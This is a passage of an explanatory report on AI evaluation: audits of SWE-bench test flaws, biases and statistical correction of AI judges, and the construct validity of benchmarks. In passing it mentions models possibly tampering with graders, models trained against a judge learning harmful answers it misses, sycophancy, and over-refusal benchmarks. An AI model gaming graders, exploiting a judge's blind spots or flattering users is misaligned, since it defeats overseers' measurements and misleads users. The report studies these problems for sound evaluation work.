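Auditing the tasks that a model fails is an efficient way to find tests that are too strict, but it usually misses tests that are too lax, because a wrong patch that passes looks like a success and nobody has a reason to inspect it. OpenAI's February audit had this limitation. In July, the filter covered the whole benchmark, but the agents still found fewer than half as many lax tests as the engineers did.

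Researchers who recheck patches that passed find many errors. *UTBoost* (2025) added tests written by a language model, corrected the program that read the results, and identified 169 patches on SWE-bench Verified that had wrongly passed. The corrections changed 11 of the 45 leaderboard positions examined. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) generated plausible but wrong patches and wrote tests to catch them. Their tests rejected about a fifth of the previously passing patches from the 30 leading systems. The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth.

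Some of these mistakes are in changes that the fix didn't require. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) attributes 36.4% of the certainly incorrect patches to such mistakes. The benchmark's tests may not cover the parts of the program that these changes affect.

METR's larger experiment used human reviewers instead of more tests. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches and some of the original human fixes, without knowing which were which. They would have accepted only 68% of the human fixes, so METR scaled the results to allow for their strictness. After this adjustment, they would have accepted roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. But they rejected some patches for poor style, which the benchmark was not meant to measure, and the models could not respond to comments as a human developer would.

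Aggarwal and Hu's looser tests would raise scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 12 points, while Yu and colleagues' stricter tests would lower the leading score by almost 17. Neither result can be taken as the true score, because new tests can demand details that the task description leaves open, as Brand and Denain point out, and loosened tests can accept wrong patches. A good estimate of the net bias would require applying both corrections to the same patches and having people check the disputed cases.

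### Can the auditors be trusted?

OpenAI used AI agents to help decide whether tests were unfair to AI models. If the agents misread a description in the same way as the model attempting the task, they may blame the test for the model's own failure. The engineers provide some protection against this, and they judged more tasks broken than the agent review did. But they saw only the 286 tasks the automated filter flagged, so they could not catch any broken tasks it missed.

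One AI reviewer is not enough, because error rates vary between models. On tasks known to be fine, Aggarwal and Hu found that GPT-6.1 Sol working alone wrongly flagged 18%, while Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly flagged 4%. Requiring both to agree also gave 4%, and still caught 89% of the tasks that human audits had identified as too strict. Adding the second model did not make Claude more accurate in this experiment, but nobody could have known beforehand which of the two to trust. Two models may also make the same mistake, in which case their agreement makes it look more credible.

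A stronger method is to accept no verdict based on judgement alone. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) used it to audit 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection used for training. To support a verdict that a test was too strict, an AI agent had to write an alternative fix and run it to show that the test rejected it. When Claude and GPT models disagreed or were unsure, they reviewed each other's examples. This debate covered 374 tasks and cleared 171 of them. Running the code proves that the test rejects the fix, but whether the fix is correct remains a matter of judgement. The two groups of models still disagreed on 128 of the 1,091 tasks whose tests were finally judged too strict.

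OpenAI also has a commercial interest, because its models compete on these benchmarks. It chose the February audit's tasks from those its own o3 had failed, so any flaw it found excused a failure by an OpenAI model. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the July audit to the 8th, the same week OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI had helped create the first benchmark and had recommended the second, so both audits meant admitting a mistake.

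Other organisations have found similar problems in SWE-bench Pro. In May, before OpenAI's audit, Datacurve reported that the automatic grader had misjudged about a third of the attempts Datacurve reviewed, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*. ProPakistani's *New Benchmark Ends Competition Among Leading AI Models* (2026) describes the sample as 30 random tasks, with three attempts by each of ten model configurations. Random selection avoids the bias of reviewing only failures, but 30 tasks is a small sample. Datacurve also had an interest in the result because it was promoting a rival benchmark.

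Aggarwal and Hu, of Purdue University, flagged 35% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks for over-strict tests alone, or 31% after excluding 75 tasks already known to have this fault. AI judges produced both figures, but the researchers had no competing benchmark to promote, and their result is close to OpenAI's.

### How the benchmarks' makers responded

Scale AI largely confirmed the criticism, although it had the most to lose from it. In October 2026, Dan and colleagues, from Scale AI and the AI company Reflection AI, released a revised benchmark after repairing or removing 480 of the 731 tasks (66%). This figure is not directly comparable with OpenAI's 30%. For 223 of the repaired tasks, the only specific change was to the grading files, for instance to stop the grader running a project's entire test suite when it needed only a few tests. Other repairs added a missing requirement to the instructions.

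Their procedure addressed some weaknesses of AI-assisted auditing. Engineers reviewed all 200 tasks that AI-assisted audits had flagged in the last round, and left 45 unchanged because they found the complaints unfounded. They accepted a rewritten instruction only if a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the gold patch, could work from the new text alone and write a solution that passed the hidden tests. The team also blocked internet access during the test and graded each patch on a fresh copy of the software to keep models from tampering with the grader.

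The revised benchmark has 642 tasks, and Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of them. The 95% confidence interval for its score, 98.4–99.8%, overlaps heavily with that of Claude Fable 5.1, which scored 99.1%. The repairs therefore revealed that the benchmark is saturated, at least for the best models. Dan and colleagues offer a set of 51 harder tasks on which scores range from 52.9% to 98.0%, but each task is worth about 2 percentage points, so small differences mean little.

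The SWE-bench website describes the Verified set as human-reviewed, with clear problem descriptions and correct tests. That description matches the aim of the 2024 screening but does not address the specific faults that OpenAI reported in 2026.

### How test settings change the score

A perfect set of tasks can still produce a biased score, because the score also depends on how someone runs the test. To work on code, a model needs a scaffold, the software that gives it instructions and tools and carries out its commands. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing only the scaffold changes the score by up to 11% for GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

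The effect varies between models, so it biases comparisons between them. In Brand and Denain's examples, Claude 3.7 rose from 62.3% to 70.2% with a custom scaffold, and GPT-4o rose from 23% to 33.2% with the Agentless scaffold instead of SWE-Agent. DeepSeek reported 57.6% for its R1-0528 model, also using Agentless, but Epoch AI measured 33% with its own tools. Some models failed to use Epoch's tools properly.

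Giving every model the same simple scaffold makes the models easier to compare, and the SWE-bench developers do this for one of their leaderboards. But a simple scaffold may not bring out a model's best performance, which matters if a developer wants to know whether the model is dangerous. A scaffold designed for one model comes closer to showing its full ability but makes comparison with other models less fair. Release reviewers who want to know both how a model compares with others and whether it is dangerous may need to run the test both ways.

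The computing resources available during a test can also affect a model's score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) compares the same Claude model's scores on the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings. The score was 6 points higher with no limit than with the strictest limit. Up to about three times the recommended resources, raising the limit mostly prevented crashes that had little effect on the score. Beyond that, it let the model succeed with methods that need more resources, such as installing large software packages, so the test no longer measured quite the same skill. On SWE-bench, five times the memory added only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points unless the settings are known to match.

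Scores also differ between runs with identical settings. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, reports from 60,000 attempts on SWE-bench Verified that a single-run score could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on which run is chosen. Averaging several runs reduces this noise, but not the bias from the scaffold or the computer.

Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits in February 2026. Scores rose significantly, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, so the organisation retested key models and removed the older results from its default graph. A developer that compares a new model with its predecessor also needs to retest the old model, because the old model's published score may come from a test with different settings.

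## How is an AI judge checked, and can its bias be corrected?

Developers often use an AI judge, a language model that grades the outputs of another model, when automated tests can't assess the answers and people can't grade tens of thousands of them. Tests can check a software patch, for example, but not whether advice is sound or a compliment is excessive.

The judge receives instructions, a question and at least one answer, and returns a verdict. In pairwise grading, it picks the better of two models' answers or declares a tie, and each model's score is its win rate. In single-answer grading, it checks one answer against a rubric or an answer key, and the score is the share of answers that pass. Either method can show whether a new model beats the old one, but checking a model against a fixed limit, such as a maximum rate of harmful answers, requires single-answer grading.

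### Position, length and self-preference

Position bias favours an answer because it comes first, or because it comes second. Length bias favours the longer of two equally good answers. Self-preference favours text from the judge itself or from related models, so using a developer's own model as the judge would bias any comparison between that model and a competitor's. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) lists all three as known biases, along with a preference for confident answers.

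Self-preference is hard to measure because a judge that rates its own model's answers highly may be right about them, so researchers need questions with known answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) used such questions for another purpose, but its results bear on self-preference. Google's Gemma 4 31B graded the reasoning of Gemma 3 12B, an older model from the same family, and Qwen 2.5 7B on multiple-choice questions. The judge underrated Gemma 3 relative to Qwen 2.5 by about 4 points in mathematics, 7 in law and 16 in biology, and was accurate in engineering. It did not favour the model from its own family, but it was grading small models on questions with definite answers. Self-preference may be stronger in open-ended writing, where style counts for more.

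Position and length are easier to measure, and there are good figures from 2026.

### A test of 21 judges

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models as judges, from the small Qwen 3 8B to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In March and April 2026, they collected about 541,000 judgments in 118 runs on three benchmarks:

- MT-Bench, with 2,391 pairs of answers and the preferences of human experts
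- JudgeBench, with 350 items in mathematics, coding, writing and analysis, labelled for objective correctness
- RewardBench, with 2,981 pairs in which one answer is marked as the better

The researchers used three protocols. To measure agreement, they compared one verdict per item with the human label. To measure consistency, they repeated each judgment three to five times in both answer orders, on MT-Bench and JudgeBench only. To audit bias, they showed each MT-Bench pair in both orders and recorded answer lengths. They switched off or limited the models' extended reasoning where they could, so the same models might do better with it fully on.

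### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

The obvious way to check a judge is to count how often it agrees with people, but two graders will sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose people flag 30 of 1,000 answers as harmful and an AI judge also flags 30, but only 5 answers are flagged by both. They agree on 950 answers, or 95%. Two graders who each flagged 3% at random would agree on 94.2%, so kappa is only 0.14. The low value is appropriate because the judge missed 25 of the 30 harmful answers.

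In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) measured whether judges repeated their own verdicts and preferred another statistic, Gwet's AC1, because kappa can be low or undefined when nearly all verdicts are the same. AC1 is a reasonable choice for checking repeatability, but in the example above it would be about 0.95 for a judge that misses most of the harm.

On MT-Bench, the judges in Norman and colleagues' study matched the experts' choice 79–85% of the time, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. The researchers attribute this gap of 34 to 41 points to chance agreement, but chance can explain only a small part of it. If the three possible verdicts (first answer, second answer or tie) are equally common, chance agreement is one third, and 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.775. However, the percentages leave out pairs that the experts called a tie, while kappa apparently includes them.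 A kappa of 0.51 would then correspond to about 67% agreement across all pairs. The judges' main weakness on MT-Bench may therefore be picking a winner when experts see a tie. This is a serious fault in release reviews, because a new version often differs only slightly from the old one.

How well a judge scores also depends on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench but the twentieth-highest on JudgeBench, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro was in the top three on all three benchmarks. GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 had nearly the same kappa on MT-Bench (0.451 and 0.457) but very different ones on JudgeBench (0.309 and 0.606). A developer that validates a judge against people's preferences therefore learns little about how well it recognises factual errors.

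### The position-swap test

To test for position bias, researchers have the AI judge grade each pair of answers twice, in opposite orders. The flip rate is the share of pairs for which the verdict changes. Norman and colleagues also report position bias as how far the first answer's win rate is from 50%. Qwen 3 8B had a position bias of 0.192, so the first answer won either about 69% or about 31% of the time.

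The table gives results for seven of the judges. Repeat agreement is a reliability coefficient, with a maximum of 1, for runs repeated with nothing changed. The last three columns are for MT-Bench.

| Judge | Kappa, MT-Bench | Kappa, JudgeBench | Position bias | Flip rate | Repeat agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 | 0.841 | 0.038 | 3.5% | 0.977 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 | 0.875 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 0.958 |
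| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 | 0.283 | 0.057 | 7.7% | 0.954 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.457 | 0.606 | 0.083 | 11.4% | 0.932 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.437 | 0.578 | 0.125 | 12.2% | 0.988 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.430 | 0.715 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 0.888 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.406 | 0.289 | 0.192 | 18.9% | 0.992 |

Earlier studies cited by Norman and colleagues found flip rates of 25–50%. The average in 2026 was about 10% on MT-Bench and 17% on the harder JudgeBench. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less often on JudgeBench, about 2% of the time.

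A judge with low position bias can still give inconsistent verdicts. MiniMax M2.7 changed its verdict on 18% of pairs when the order was reversed, but the changes went in both directions and mostly cancelled out in the average. Some of them were probably random, since this judge was also less consistent than most judges when the order stayed the same.

Swapping the order of the answers can also partly correct position bias. A developer can run every comparison in both orders and count a win only if the same answer wins twice. This doubles the number of judgments but needs no human labels. It does not correct length bias or self-preference, because changing the order does not change an answer's length or which model wrote it.

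### Why a consistent judge can be wrong

Qwen 3 8B had the most repeatable verdicts in the consistency test, but it also had the largest position bias and one of the lowest kappas on JudgeBench. Gemini 2.5 Flash was nearly as repeatable and had the second-largest position bias. A judge can be both repeatable and biased. For example, a judge that always picked the first answer would have perfect repeat agreement regardless of what the answers contained.

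Shergadwala found a similar problem in the reasons that judges give. Four judges checked the output of two human-resources applications against yes-or-no questions. They repeated their verdicts more than 99% of the time, but their stated reasons were much less stable. On tasks such as counting words, the most common justification appeared in as few as 19% of runs, because the judges reported different numbers. A reviewer therefore cannot rely on the written explanation as evidence, though the verdicts may still be right, since two slightly different counts can both put a text under its word limit. Shergadwala recommends using ordinary code for anything it can check.

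Norman and colleagues suggest that before using a judge, people should at least report kappa, swap positions, repeat the judgments three or more times, use at least two different kinds of benchmark, and look for position bias whenever repeat agreement exceeds 0.95. These checks would screen out bad judges, but none of them requires answers from the model under review, so a judge that passes may still be biased for or against that model.

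Good agreement with people can even raise the risk of a false finding. In Arawjo's simulations comparing raw judge scores between groups, that risk peaked when the judge agreed almost perfectly with people, for many measures of agreement on numerical scores. A likely reason is that an accurate judge produces little noise. Suppose a judge tracks human ratings closely but adds 0.2 points on a ten-point scale to any answer with bullet points. If only the new model uses bullet points, it gets a small, steady and undeserved lead. With so little noise in the scores to hide it, that lead becomes statistically significant.

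### Adjusting for length

One way to correct a judge is to adjust its results for a bias whose cause is known. AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, tended to favor long answers. In 2024, Dubois and colleagues introduced a length-controlled version. It fits a statistical model that predicts the judge's verdicts partly from the difference in length between the two answers, then uses it to estimate what the win rate would be if the answers were equally long. If a wordy model wins 60% of its comparisons and length accounts for an estimated 8 points of that, the adjusted win rate is 52%.

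The adjustment avoids the expense of collecting human labels for each new model, but it leaves every other bias in place. It also removes any credit that longer answers earn by being more complete.

Later results suggest that length bias has shrunk. Using a measure from the same work, Norman and colleagues found that the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. They contrast this with research from 2023 in which style and length accounted for 20–40% of the variation in verdicts, and recommend that validation no longer concentrate on length. However, they used only one set of grading instructions, and a biased judge can still show a correlation near zero if the better answers happened to be shorter. Even so, applying a length penalty estimated on a 2024 judge to one of these newer judges would probably add an error. Several of the newer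 judges also still had substantial position bias, which length control does not address.

### Correcting for known error rates

A developer can also correct for a judge's errors without knowing their cause, if it knows how often they occur. Take a judge that looks for harmful answers. Its sensitivity is the share of harmful answers that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless answers that it passes. The flagged answers are a mixture of correct flags and false alarms:

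observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proposes it for AI judges. Suppose the judge flags 12% of a new model's answers as harmful and has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. The corrected rate is 0.07 / 0.75, or 9.3%. Out of 1,000 answers, about 93 are harmful, and the judge flags about 75 of them. It also wrongly flags about 45 of the 907 harmless answers, for a total of 120 flags.

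The result depends heavily on the specificity because, when most answers are harmless, even a small change in the false-alarm rate can change the result a lot. If the specificity is really 0.90 on the new model, the corrected rate is 0.02 / 0.70, or 2.9%, and about four out of five flags are false alarms. A developer that allows at most 5% harmful answers would release the model at 2.9%, but would have blocked it based on the first figure.

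For this judge, the correction lowers the reported rate when the true rate is below 20% and raises it when the true rate is above 20%. It therefore usually makes the model look safer when harms are rare. Because this gives the developer a reason to want the correction, outsiders have reason to ask where the error rates came from.

The developer has to estimate those rates from answers that people have labelled, which adds uncertainty. With 5,000 judged answers and 300 randomly chosen human labels, the 95% interval around 9.3% runs from about 5.5% to 13%. Judging more answers would barely narrow this interval, since nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 300 labels. Lee and colleagues show how to reduce that uncertainty by choosing how many harmful and harmless answers to label. Under their rule, the developer would label nearly four harmless answers for every harmful one for this judge.

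A corrected judge doesn't always give a more precise result than using the same number of human labels to grade the answers directly. On Chatbot Arena, none of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested did, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, even the small GPT-4.1-mini was good enough to do so.

### Error rates from another model

Human labels are expensive, so evaluators may want to measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them for each new model. Lee and colleagues point out that this is valid even if the new model gives a different share of correct answers, provided the judge's error rates are the same for that model.

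Fiedler tested that condition with Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, was given each model's reasoning without its final answer and assessed whether it led to the correct one. In biology, Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the judge's raw scores put it 12.7 points behind. When Fiedler corrected both models' scores with error rates measured on Qwen, Gemma 3 fell 33 points behind, and the 95% interval, from 19 to 49 points behind, excluded the true difference. The judge had recognised 99% of Qwen's sound answers but only 75% of Gemma's.

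The problem was milder in other subjects. In engineering, the same judge's specificity was 0.80 for Qwen and 0.64 for Gemma 3, a much larger difference than in the 12% example. The correction inflated Gemma 3's lead from a true 1.2 points to 20.8.

The formula magnifies such differences because it divides by Youden's J, a measure of judge quality equal to sensitivity + specificity − 1. If J is 0.75, a mismatch in the error rates grows by a third. If J is 0.1, it grows tenfold. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference between the two, with confidence intervals. A clear difference is a good reason not to use the same error rates for both models, but failing to find one is weak evidence that sharing them is safe. In mathematics, the interval for the difference included zero, yet the shared correction showed a clear lead for Qwen when the two models were nearly equal.

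These judges were weak by current standards, with J between 0.09 and 0.67, and they did not have the final answer. Better judges should do less damage. But a release review always concerns a new model, whose phrasing may be new to the judge, so the developer cannot assume that the old error rates apply.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference starts from a fresh sample of the new model's own answers. The judge grades all the answers, people label a small random sample, and the developer adds the average difference between human and judge in that sample:

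estimate = judge's average over all answers + average of (human label − judge's verdict) in the sample

Suppose the judge flags 12% of 5,000 answers as harmful. In a random sample of 300, it flags 39 and people find 31 harmful. The human rate in the sample is lower than the judge's by 8/300, or 2.7 points, and subtracting this from 12% gives an estimate of 9.3%. The human labels alone would have given 10.3%. The corrected estimate is lower because, by chance, the judge flagged a larger share of the sample (13%) than of the full set (12%).

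A refinement called PPI++ puts a weight on the judge's contribution. A weight of 0 removes that contribution, a weight of 1 gives the formula above, and the developer picks the weight that makes the estimate most precise. If the judge is poor, the best weight is close to 0 and the estimate relies mostly on the human labels, which the error-rate formula doesn't allow.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive the variance of each method and prove that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference is more precise than the error-rate correction. For the judge in the example, their formulas give these margins:

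| Method, with 300 random human labels | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Error-rate correction | ±3.8 points |
| Human labels alone | ±3.3 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±3.0 points |
| PPI++ with the best weight (0.57) | ±2.5 points |

With PPI++, the 300 human labels combined with the judge's scores are about as useful as 520 human labels alone. This saves a useful amount of labeling, but far less than using no people would. Arawjo's rule of thumb is that a judge is worth using if the squared correlation between its scores and human scores is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. The judge in the example is just above the first threshold, at 0.45.

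The method assumes that people label a random sample of the answers the judge grades. Reviewers often prefer to look at flagged answers, where the problems are, but 38% of the flags in the example are false alarms. If people labelled only flagged answers, the formula would subtract 38 points from 12% and give a negative rate of harm. Choosing items in response to earlier results also breaks the standard method. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work in this area assumes items are not chosen this way, and develops a version for rankings in which earlier votes influence which models are compared next.

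The sample of human labels must also be large enough. Arawjo's software gives no results with fewer than 15 labels, which is a bare minimum. Even the full method, PPI++, was inaccurate in Fiedler's biology test. It correctly put Gemma 3 ahead but estimated the lead at 14.9 points instead of 4.8, and its interval narrowly excluded the true value.

Finally, the method treats the human labels as the truth. If the labels are ratings from users who like flattery, even a perfect correction will reproduce their bias. Correcting an AI judge against such ratings would have made it better at predicting the A/B test that misled OpenAI in April 2025, but worse at detecting sycophancy.

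### When correction is safe

A developer can rely on a corrected score if it has recently measured the judge's error on the model under review, using labels that the judge did not influence.

Measurements of a judge's error rates can go out of date because the judge can change. Norman and colleagues warn that companies sometimes update hosted models without announcing it, and they describe their results as a snapshot of March and April 2026. Changing the judge's instructions or the rubric can also alter its error rates, so either change calls for new labels.

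The labels have to be for the new model's answers, especially if the developer trained it with scores from this judge or a similar one, because such training rewards harmful answers that the judge misses. Suppose this reduced the judge's sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.50, and the judge still flagged 12% of answers. The true rate of harmful answers would be 15.6%, but a correction using the old sensitivity would still give 9.3%. Fresh labels would reveal the change, provided that people recognise the harm that the judge misses.

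Reviewers who can see the judge's verdict may go along with it, and the measured difference between their verdicts and the judge's then misses each error they accept. If reviewers in the 300-answer sample accepted half of the judge's errors of each kind, the correction would shrink from 2.7 points to 1.3, and the estimate would be 10.7%. The engineers in OpenAI's SWE-bench Pro audit guarded against this by judging each task before seeing the AI's verdict.

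A developer that cannot meet these conditions can still calculate a range. If it knows only that the judge's specificity lies between 0.90 and 0.95, the harmful rate in the example lies between 2.9% and 9.3%, before allowing for sampling error. That range does not show whether the model meets a 5% limit. In such cases, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than searching for the correction method that gives the most favourable answer.

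## How can one tell whether a metric measures what the decision needs?

A benchmark can have sound tasks and an accurate grader and still measure the wrong thing. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model treats men and women differently, but the test it uses mostly measures how carefully the model reads. The scores may accurately measure careful reading but are poor evidence about discrimination. This is a problem of construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) defines as the degree to which a benchmark score provides evidence for claims about what the benchmark is meant to measure.

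The idea comes from psychological testing, which deals with traits such as personality that nobody can observe directly. Honesty and safety in AI models can't be observed directly either, so evaluators have no true value to compare the score with and have to build a case from several kinds of evidence.

### Coverage of the construct

Evidence of content validity shows that the tasks cover all the important parts of the construct. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that reuses questions from AIME, a mathematics exam. Because AIME bans calculators, its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model can do well on the benchmark and still fail with larger numbers. OpenAI's checks in April 2025 had a bigger gap, because none of the offline evaluations it used for deployment decisions covered sycophancy.

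Tasks can also require skills that have nothing to do with the construct. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) calls the resulting differences in scores construct-irrelevant variance, and gives the example that fluent or wordy text can raise a score without any gain in the skill itself. Strict answer formats can lower a score, because a model that reasons well still loses points for a formatting mistake. Bean and colleagues suggest testing the formatting skill separately and letting the model retry.

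### Agreement with other measures

If two tests measure the same property, models that do well on one should usually do well on the other. This agreement is called convergent validity. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, which they grouped by what each was supposed to measure. They excluded eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or had formatting problems, then compared how the other 48 ranked the models.

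Capability benchmarks in the same group generally produced similar rankings, but safety benchmarks often did not. Among benchmarks for bias, for refusal and for detecting unsafe content, many pairs of rankings had correlations near or below zero. A good result on one bias benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model will do well on another. "Bias" may cover several properties that need not occur together, so Desai and colleagues don't conclude that these benchmarks are badly made. Either way, a developer has to decide which kind of bias matters for the release and choose a test for it.

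*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) warns that agreement between indicators can also mislead, because they may share the same bias. Desai and colleagues found signs of this in a regression that predicted how similarly two benchmarks rank models. Sharing a scoring format had about twice the weight of sharing a construct (0.275 against 0.138). When they divided formats only into AI-judged and all others, the weight for format rose to 0.526, and sharing a construct no longer predicted greater similarity. If three AI-judged safety benchmarks all favour the new model, they may agree because of the judge or because all three require free-text answers.

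### Separation from measures of other things

A test should also correlate less with tests of other properties than with tests of the same property, which is called discriminant validity. BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, includes questions like "Maria and John often go to the gym together. Who is strong?" The correct answer is that it can't be determined from the text. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons poorly. Desai and colleagues found that model rankings by BBQ accuracy resemble rankings by reasoning benchmarks more than rankings by other bias benchmarks. The average correlation was 0.15 higher with the reasoning benchmarks (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23).

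BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that developers report for new commercial models. A new model usually reasons better than its predecessor, so it will probably score better on BBQ even if it treats people no more fairly, which biases the comparison between them in favour of release.

A refusal test rewards a model for declining harmful requests, and an over-refusal test penalises it for declining harmless ones. Models that do well on one tend to do badly on the other. A developer that used only the refusal test would give a perfect score to a model that declined everything.

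Capabilities are harder to separate, because strong models tend to do well on everything. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) examined whether "economic" benchmarks, which are meant to represent paid professional work, measure anything beyond general ability. The main analysis used 96 model configurations with scores on twelve benchmarks, four of them economic. A factor analysis, which looks for groups of scores that rise and fall together, found no separate economic factor. But when Zhu predicted each economic score from the other eleven benchmarks, using three factors worked better than using a single general one. The extra factors lowered mean squared error by only 0.037, on scores with a variance of 1, and with some prediction methods the single factor did better. Zhu concludes that anyone who claims a benchmark is valid should state which test the claim rests on.

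### Prediction of outcomes in use

For a release decision, the most useful evidence for a metric is that its scores predict what happens when people use the model. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised study, compared models' scores on medical exam questions with how well members of the public did using the same models for advice. The exam scores were higher in 26 of 30 comparisons, as the researchers had expected. More seriously, the two sets of results were largely uncorrelated, so the exam scores did little to help predict where the interactions would fail. Replacing the human participants with AI-simulated users did not solve the problem, because the models scored better with simulated users than with real ones and the two sets of results were only weakly correlated.

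Cleaning up a benchmark may not make it more predictive either. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) tested 23 open models on four commonsense benchmarks and on revised versions that drop or reword problematic questions. Three of the four revisions left the ranking of models largely unchanged, and the revised versions were no better than the originals at predicting performance on eight other tasks that require similar reasoning. Some of those tasks were small, one with 31 items, so part of the weak prediction may be noise. Still, an item-level audit like OpenAI's can show that a benchmark's tasks are fair without showing that its scores predict anything useful.

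Developers learn how a model behaves in use only after releasing it. Before release, they can check whether a metric predicted the behaviour of earlier models, as OpenAI did when it compared its alignment tests with production data, but they must assume that the relationship holds for the new model.

### Fit for research, unfit for release

A metric can be valid for one use and not another. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* argues that evaluators must demonstrate validity "for the claim and use at issue". *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) describes how evaluations fail, even with accurate data, when people collect the data for one purpose and treat it as evidence for a different claim.

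BBQ accuracy is a reasonable metric for studying whether models answer "unknown" when a text leaves a question open, but it is a poor one for deciding whether a model is fair enough to screen job applications.

Even a metric that measures the right construct may be too coarse for a release decision. Suppose that, across many models, a benchmark and the outcome that matters each have a standard deviation of 10 points and correlate at 0.9, which is excellent for studying broad trends. If a new version of one model scores 2 points higher than the old version, the best prediction is that its outcome will be 1.8 points better, but the typical error in predicting the difference between two models is about 6.2 points. The new version therefore has only about a 61% chance of having the better outcome. Two versions of the same model probably share some quirks, which would make the comparison more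 reliable, but a developer would need evidence of that before relying on it.

### What 445 benchmark papers reported

Bean and colleagues examined how often benchmark creators provide evidence of validity. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024, and kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. They used GPT-4o mini to narrow these to 522 that seemed relevant. Twenty-nine experts then selected 445 articles that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one, and answered a fixed set of questions about each.

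| Finding | Share of the 445 articles |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Presented any evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with others for similar constructs | 35.2% |
| Compared it with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |

Nearly half of the definitions (47.8%) were contested, meaning that the term has many possible definitions or no clear one. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. In 12.3% of the articles, the creators took all their tasks from whatever data was readily available, and in another 27.0% they took some.

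These percentages describe what benchmark creators reported, so they can't show how many benchmarks are valid. They are also approximate, since agreement was limited in the sample of 46 articles that the team reviewed twice (average kappa of only 0.524). The review also left out benchmarks that companies published without peer review, which developers may rely on in release decisions.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to people who build benchmarks:

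1. Define the construct, including what it leaves out, and measure its parts separately.
2. Keep unrelated skills, such as formatting, from affecting the score.
3. Choose tasks that represent the whole range of possible tasks.
4. Explain the limitations of any reused data.
5. Check for contamination and keep some tasks private.
6. Report sample sizes and uncertainty.
7. Analyse the errors that models make, to see whether they reflect the construct or something else.
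8. Justify the choice of tasks and metrics, and compare the benchmark with existing ones.

They apply the list to GSM8K, a set of primary-school mathematics problems, and judge it generally valid for that kind of mathematics, although contamination has probably raised scores over time. They are less satisfied with using its scores as evidence of general logical reasoning. A developer reviewing someone else's benchmark could use the same list, starting with the definition, because judging the other points requires knowing what the benchmark is meant to measure.

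### When a metric meets a new dataset

Evidence that a metric is valid may not carry over to new material, even if the metric is meant to measure the same thing. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026) studies attribution metrics, which measure whether the sources an AI answer cites support it. A developer might use such a metric to decide whether a search assistant is reliable enough to release.

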